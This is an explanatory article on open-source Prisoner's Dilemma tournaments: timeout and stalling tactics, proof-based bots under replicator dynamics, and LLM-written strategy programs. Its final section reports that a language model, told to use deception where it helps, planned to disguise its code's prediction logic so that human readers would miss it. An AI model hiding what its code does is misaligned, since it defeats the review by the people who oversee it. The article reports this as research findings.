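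### An entry that stalled on purpose

Before the tournament, a commenter noticed that the rule left one incentive to make an opponent run out of time. Two defectors got 1 point each, but if one program defected and the other ran out of time, the defector got 1 and the other got 0. Stalling an opponent therefore didn't raise the defector's own score, but it helped a player who wanted to finish ahead of everyone else. Mennen expected the effect to be small if many people entered. He also thought that a program that examined its opponent closely enough to be caught by this would probably be trying to reach mutual cooperation, which would be worth more.

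One entrant used the trick anyway. The program cooperated with CooperateBots and waited about nine seconds before defecting against everyone else. A simulator could run it once, but not twice, and still answer within ten seconds. The entrant reasoned that anyone who ran the program twice would discover a defector and defect in return. The program would then score 1 point with or without the delay, but the delay would take a point from the opponent.

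This reasoning may have failed in at least one match. One opponent began by simulating each entry twice against a disguised DefectBot. Simulating the stalling program this way would have taken about 18 seconds, so the opponent ran out of time. The same opponent cooperated with another entry that defected against everyone, so without the delay, the stalling program might have exploited it instead of getting 1 point.

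After the tournament, a reader suggested giving both players −1 whenever either program failed to answer, so that stalling would hurt the program that stalled. But a program would also lose points when its opponent failed because of a bug in the opponent's own code. This could have happened, since one entry crashed whenever it simulated a program that used Scheme's standard command for running other code.

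### What one run with 21 entries can show

The winner scored 39 points in its 20 matches, and the next two entries scored 38 and 36. All three ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The winner defected about 80 percent of the time, and the other two about half the time.

Luck had a large influence on this result. Three entries were CooperateBots and behaved identically, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. One of the entrants, selbram, reported in *All of selbram's Comments + Replies* the average scores from another 100 runs with the same programs:

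| Entry | Original run | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Waits nine seconds, then defects | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram's simulator | 34 | 36.2 |
| Random, mostly defects | 39 | 35.0 |
| Random, half and half | 36 | 32.5 |
| Random, half and half | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three CooperateBots | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each |

The stalling program came first, and the three random programs fell to third, sixth and seventh place. Second place went to selbram, whose program copied the opponent's simulated action, but only if the opponent passed a test designed to screen out programs that ignored their input. In the original run the program defected in every match, although selbram had expected many opponents to pass and cooperate.

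The two best entries on average hardly ever cooperated. This worked because at least seven of the 21 entries ignored their opponents: the three CooperateBots, the three top scorers and a fourth random program with disguised code. Defecting against such programs always earns more, because they can't respond to it. One person had submitted CooperateBot expecting the other entrants to focus on securing cooperation and forget to exploit anyone. The CooperateBots finished 16th to 18th on average. Another entrant noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against its own copy, but submitted it unchanged. This tournament fits Oesterheld's expectation that real tournaments contain many careless entries.

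Random opponents also cause a kind of error that no default can prevent. A simulation of a random program finishes and returns a move, but the program may play a different one in the real match. The simulator then acts on a wrong prediction, because its default applies only when it has no prediction.

Running the tournament 100 times averages out luck, but the 21 opponents stay the same. With more simulators and fewer random programs, the ranking could be quite different. Also, no two entries differed only in their default. The tournament is therefore good evidence that a real field can contain many opponents that no default will influence, which favors strictness, but it does not measure how much either default affects a program's score.

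### Timeouts as a test of the opponent

In a follow-up tournament on the same forum, programs played matches of 100 rounds and could simulate each other before each move. Mutual cooperation earned 3 points per round and mutual defection 1. Some entrants used time limits to find out what kind of opponent they faced.

One program tested whether its opponent was a simulator by running it against a third program that never finishes. If the opponent timed out, it was probably simulating, and the program played tit for tat. If the opponent answered within the time limit, it could not have been simulating, so the program searched a few rounds ahead for the moves that would earn the most points. Only three entries turned out to be of this simpler, non-simulating kind, so the program's author concluded that plain tit for tat would have done about as well.

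Another entry ran its opponent against a program that simulates whatever it meets and copies the result. If the opponent was a naive simulator, the two programs would simulate each other endlessly and the run would time out. The entry cooperated if the run timed out. Otherwise it played tit for tat but defected in the last round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate.

Both entrants treated a timeout as a sign that the opponent was simulating. An opponent that simulates can foresee a defection and respond to it, so it is more likely to be a matcher than one that does not. The 2013 entrants with timers did not use this reason for leniency. It is less reliable in a one-shot game, where a defector could stall when tested and collect 3 points from any program that cooperated because it took the delay as a sign of simulation. With 100 rounds, a program that plays tit for tat after a timeout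 loses very little to such a defector.

A participant also described a strategy with a strict default that makes full cooperation the best response:

1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
2. In round 98, simulate the opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100. If it would defect in either, or if the simulation times out, defect.
3. Otherwise, cooperate.

An opponent that plans to defect at the end gets at most 3 points from the last three rounds instead of 9. Two copies of this program do not simulate each other forever, because the rounds they simulate come after round 98, and the program runs no simulations in those rounds.

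### A population of eight programs

Simulated populations avoid the luck of a single run. Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard model in which a program's share of the population grows when its average payoff is above the population's average and shrinks when below. They calculated the payoffs from the outcomes they had proved in Lean for large equal budgets.

The main study had eight programs. The table shows how many points each one gets, based on the published outcomes, if it meets all eight once, including its own copy. Two pairings, DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against EBot, depend on whether a failure certificate fits into the budget. That question is open, so the table gives totals for both cases.

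| Program | How it chooses | Points if no certificate fits | Points if certificates fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | Cooperates if it proves that the opponent cooperates | 15 | 13 |
| TitForTatBot | Copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot | 13 | 13 |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 11 | 11 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 7 | 7 |
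| CUPOD | Defects if it proves that the opponent defects | 7 | 7 |
| EBot | Defects on anyone who cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a copying program | 7 | 10 |
| DefectBot | Always defects | 6 | 6 |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot | 0 | 3 |

DUPOC scores more than twice as much as CUPOD, although it reaches mutual cooperation with fewer programs. CUPOD reaches it with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, DBot and EBot, while DUPOC reaches it only with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and a copy of itself. DUPOC earns nine of its 15 points by defecting against DBot, EBot and CUPOD, which all cooperate with it.

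DBot and EBot cooperate with DUPOC because DUPOC defects against DefectBot. To prove that they will cooperate, DUPOC must prove that its own search against DefectBot fails, which requires a certificate. If the certificate fits, DUPOC cooperates with both. It then reaches mutual cooperation with five programs but scores only 13, because it had been gaining an extra point each time it wrongly defected against a program that cooperated.

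The researchers drew 1,000 starting populations at random. All of them ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one and CUPOD in none.

| Programs left at the end | Populations |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DUPOC and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DUPOC alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DUPOC | 7 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of this game, but no population reached it.

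Without DUPOC, the surviving programs could not keep out both DefectBot and OBot. The three survivors, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC, all cooperate with one another and get 2 points per match. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two, so it can spread once CooperateBots make up more than two thirds of the population. OBot gets 3 from TitForTatBot, 2 from CooperateBot and nothing from DUPOC, so it can spread once TitForTatBot is more than twice as common as DUPOC. Keeping out both therefore requires at least one ninth of the population to be DUPOC. In the simulations, DUPOC's final share was never below 15 percent.

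CUPOD cannot last in such a population. It gets 2 from CooperateBot and TitForTatBot but loses a point to every DUPOC it meets, so its average is always below 2.

DUPOC never uses its default against the other survivors, because it can prove that all of them cooperate. The default matters against invaders such as DefectBot and OBot, and earlier, before the less successful programs die out.

When failure certificates did fit, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. The other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. DUPOC eventually grows in such a population, but extremely slowly, because among DefectBots and OBots it earns points only when it meets another copy of itself. If one program in a million is a DUPOC, its average payoff is about two millionths of a point.

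### Changing only the default

DUPOC and CUPOD differ in more than their defaults, so CoopFirst, the program with two searches, allows a fairer comparison of defaults. Its strict version, CoopFirst(D), behaves like DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues did not study the lenient version, CoopFirst(C), but the level method gives its results against the same eight programs. The table assumes that no certificate fits.

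| Opponent | DUPOC, or CoopFirst(D) | CoopFirst(C) | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DBot | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| EBot | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| OBot | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| DUPOC | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| CUPOD | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | 15 | 11 | 7 |

The lenient default accounts for four points of the eight-point gap between DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four come from looking for a proof of defection first.

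CoopFirst(C), the lenient version, scores one point less than the strict version against each of DBot, EBot, OBot and CUPOD. DBot, EBot and CUPOD cooperate with both versions, and OBot defects against both. Since none of the four matches the default, the strict version had to do better against this set of programs. Adding two programs like GuardedDUPOC, which cooperates only with the lenient version, would bring both totals to 15. Matchers would then make up two of the six unresolved opponents, and one-third is exactly the share at which the two versions tie under these payoffs.

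The lenient version could survive in a population despite its lower total. If a population consists only of CoopFirst(C) and DUPOC, each program earns 2 points in every match. Of the eight programs, only OBot can get more than 2 from either of them. It gets 3 from CoopFirst(C) but nothing from DUPOC, so DUPOC keeps OBot from spreading and protects CoopFirst(C) as long as DUPOC makes up at least a third of the population.

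### Adding and removing programs

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the study with three other sets of programs, again assuming that no certificate fits:

| Set of programs | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven: without CUPOD | 100% |
| Eight: the main study | 100% |
| Ten: with CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot | 97.5% |
| Twelve: with CIMCIC and DIMDID as well | 100% |

DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except DUPOC. DefectBot gets 3 points from it while DUPOC gets none, which can give DefectBot an advantage over DUPOC. In 23 of the 1,000 populations with ten programs, every program was still defecting at the end.

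CIMCIC solves this problem. It acts as DUPOC does against all eight of the original programs, but DupocTrollBot does not recognize it as DUPOC and cooperates with it. DIMDID, the mirror image of CIMCIC, defects if it can prove that its own defection implies the opponent's. When all twelve programs were included, CIMCIC survived alongside DUPOC in every population. In one match against each of the twelve, CIMCIC scores a total of 26, DUPOC 23, DIMDID 10 and CUPOD 8.

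DUPOC's success is thus fairly robust to these additions, but all four sets share seven programs, and none contains a deliberately slow program or one that cooperates only with lenient opponents. New programs also cannot appear during a simulation. In a real population, programmers could respond to a common default by writing something like AntiBot, which would exploit CoopFirst(C) but get nothing from DUPOC.

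### Programs written by language models

People chose the programs in these studies, but in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* language models wrote them. In the main experiments, two copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program received the other's source code as text. The models then saw the results and the opponent's code and wrote new programs, ten times in all. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing of three instructions: maximize the score, do so cooperatively, or do so with deception where it helps.

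The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first of the ten versions and much less afterward. Once the models found that simple variants of tit for tat worked well, they dropped the code analysis. They still adapted to each other between matches, when each model read its opponent's last program and wrote its own in response. Another language model judged that more than 90 percent of the later programs reacted to the opponent's previous one.

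The paper prints one complete program, written for a different game in which players collect coins on a grid. The program receives the opponent's source code but never reads it. It predicts the opponent's next move using a built-in copy of the rule from the opponent's previous version. This prediction always finishes, but it is wrong if the opponent has changed its program. The model's plan also included disguising the prediction as a simple greedy rule, so that a reader of the code would miss it.

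Deception did not reliably win. The cooperative, deceptive and plain score-maximizing types all tended to do best when paired with the cooperative type, which the other two exploited only moderately. Under replicator dynamics based on the average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In the coin game, the plain score maximizers took over.

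A separate test measured how well models predict a program's behavior from its code. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and judged whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with class names and comments removed, and 84 percent when random strings replaced all the names. Strategies that used random numbers were harder to judge. The models had to answer yes or no, so the test doesn't show how they would act if they could answer that they were unsure. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

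In one experiment that addressed uncertainty directly, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without coordinating on what counts as similar. The instructions recommended a fallback for when analysis was inconclusive and gave three examples: tit for tat, cooperating in the first round, and defecting if unsure. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

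*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* does not report which fallback the programs contained or how often they used it. The high rate of cooperation could come from programs that recognized each other, from lenient opening moves, or from tit for tat sustaining whatever happened first. The instructions suggested a lenient fallback, a strict one and one that depends on the opponent's last move. Repeating the experiment with only one of these in the instructions would show how much the default matters.
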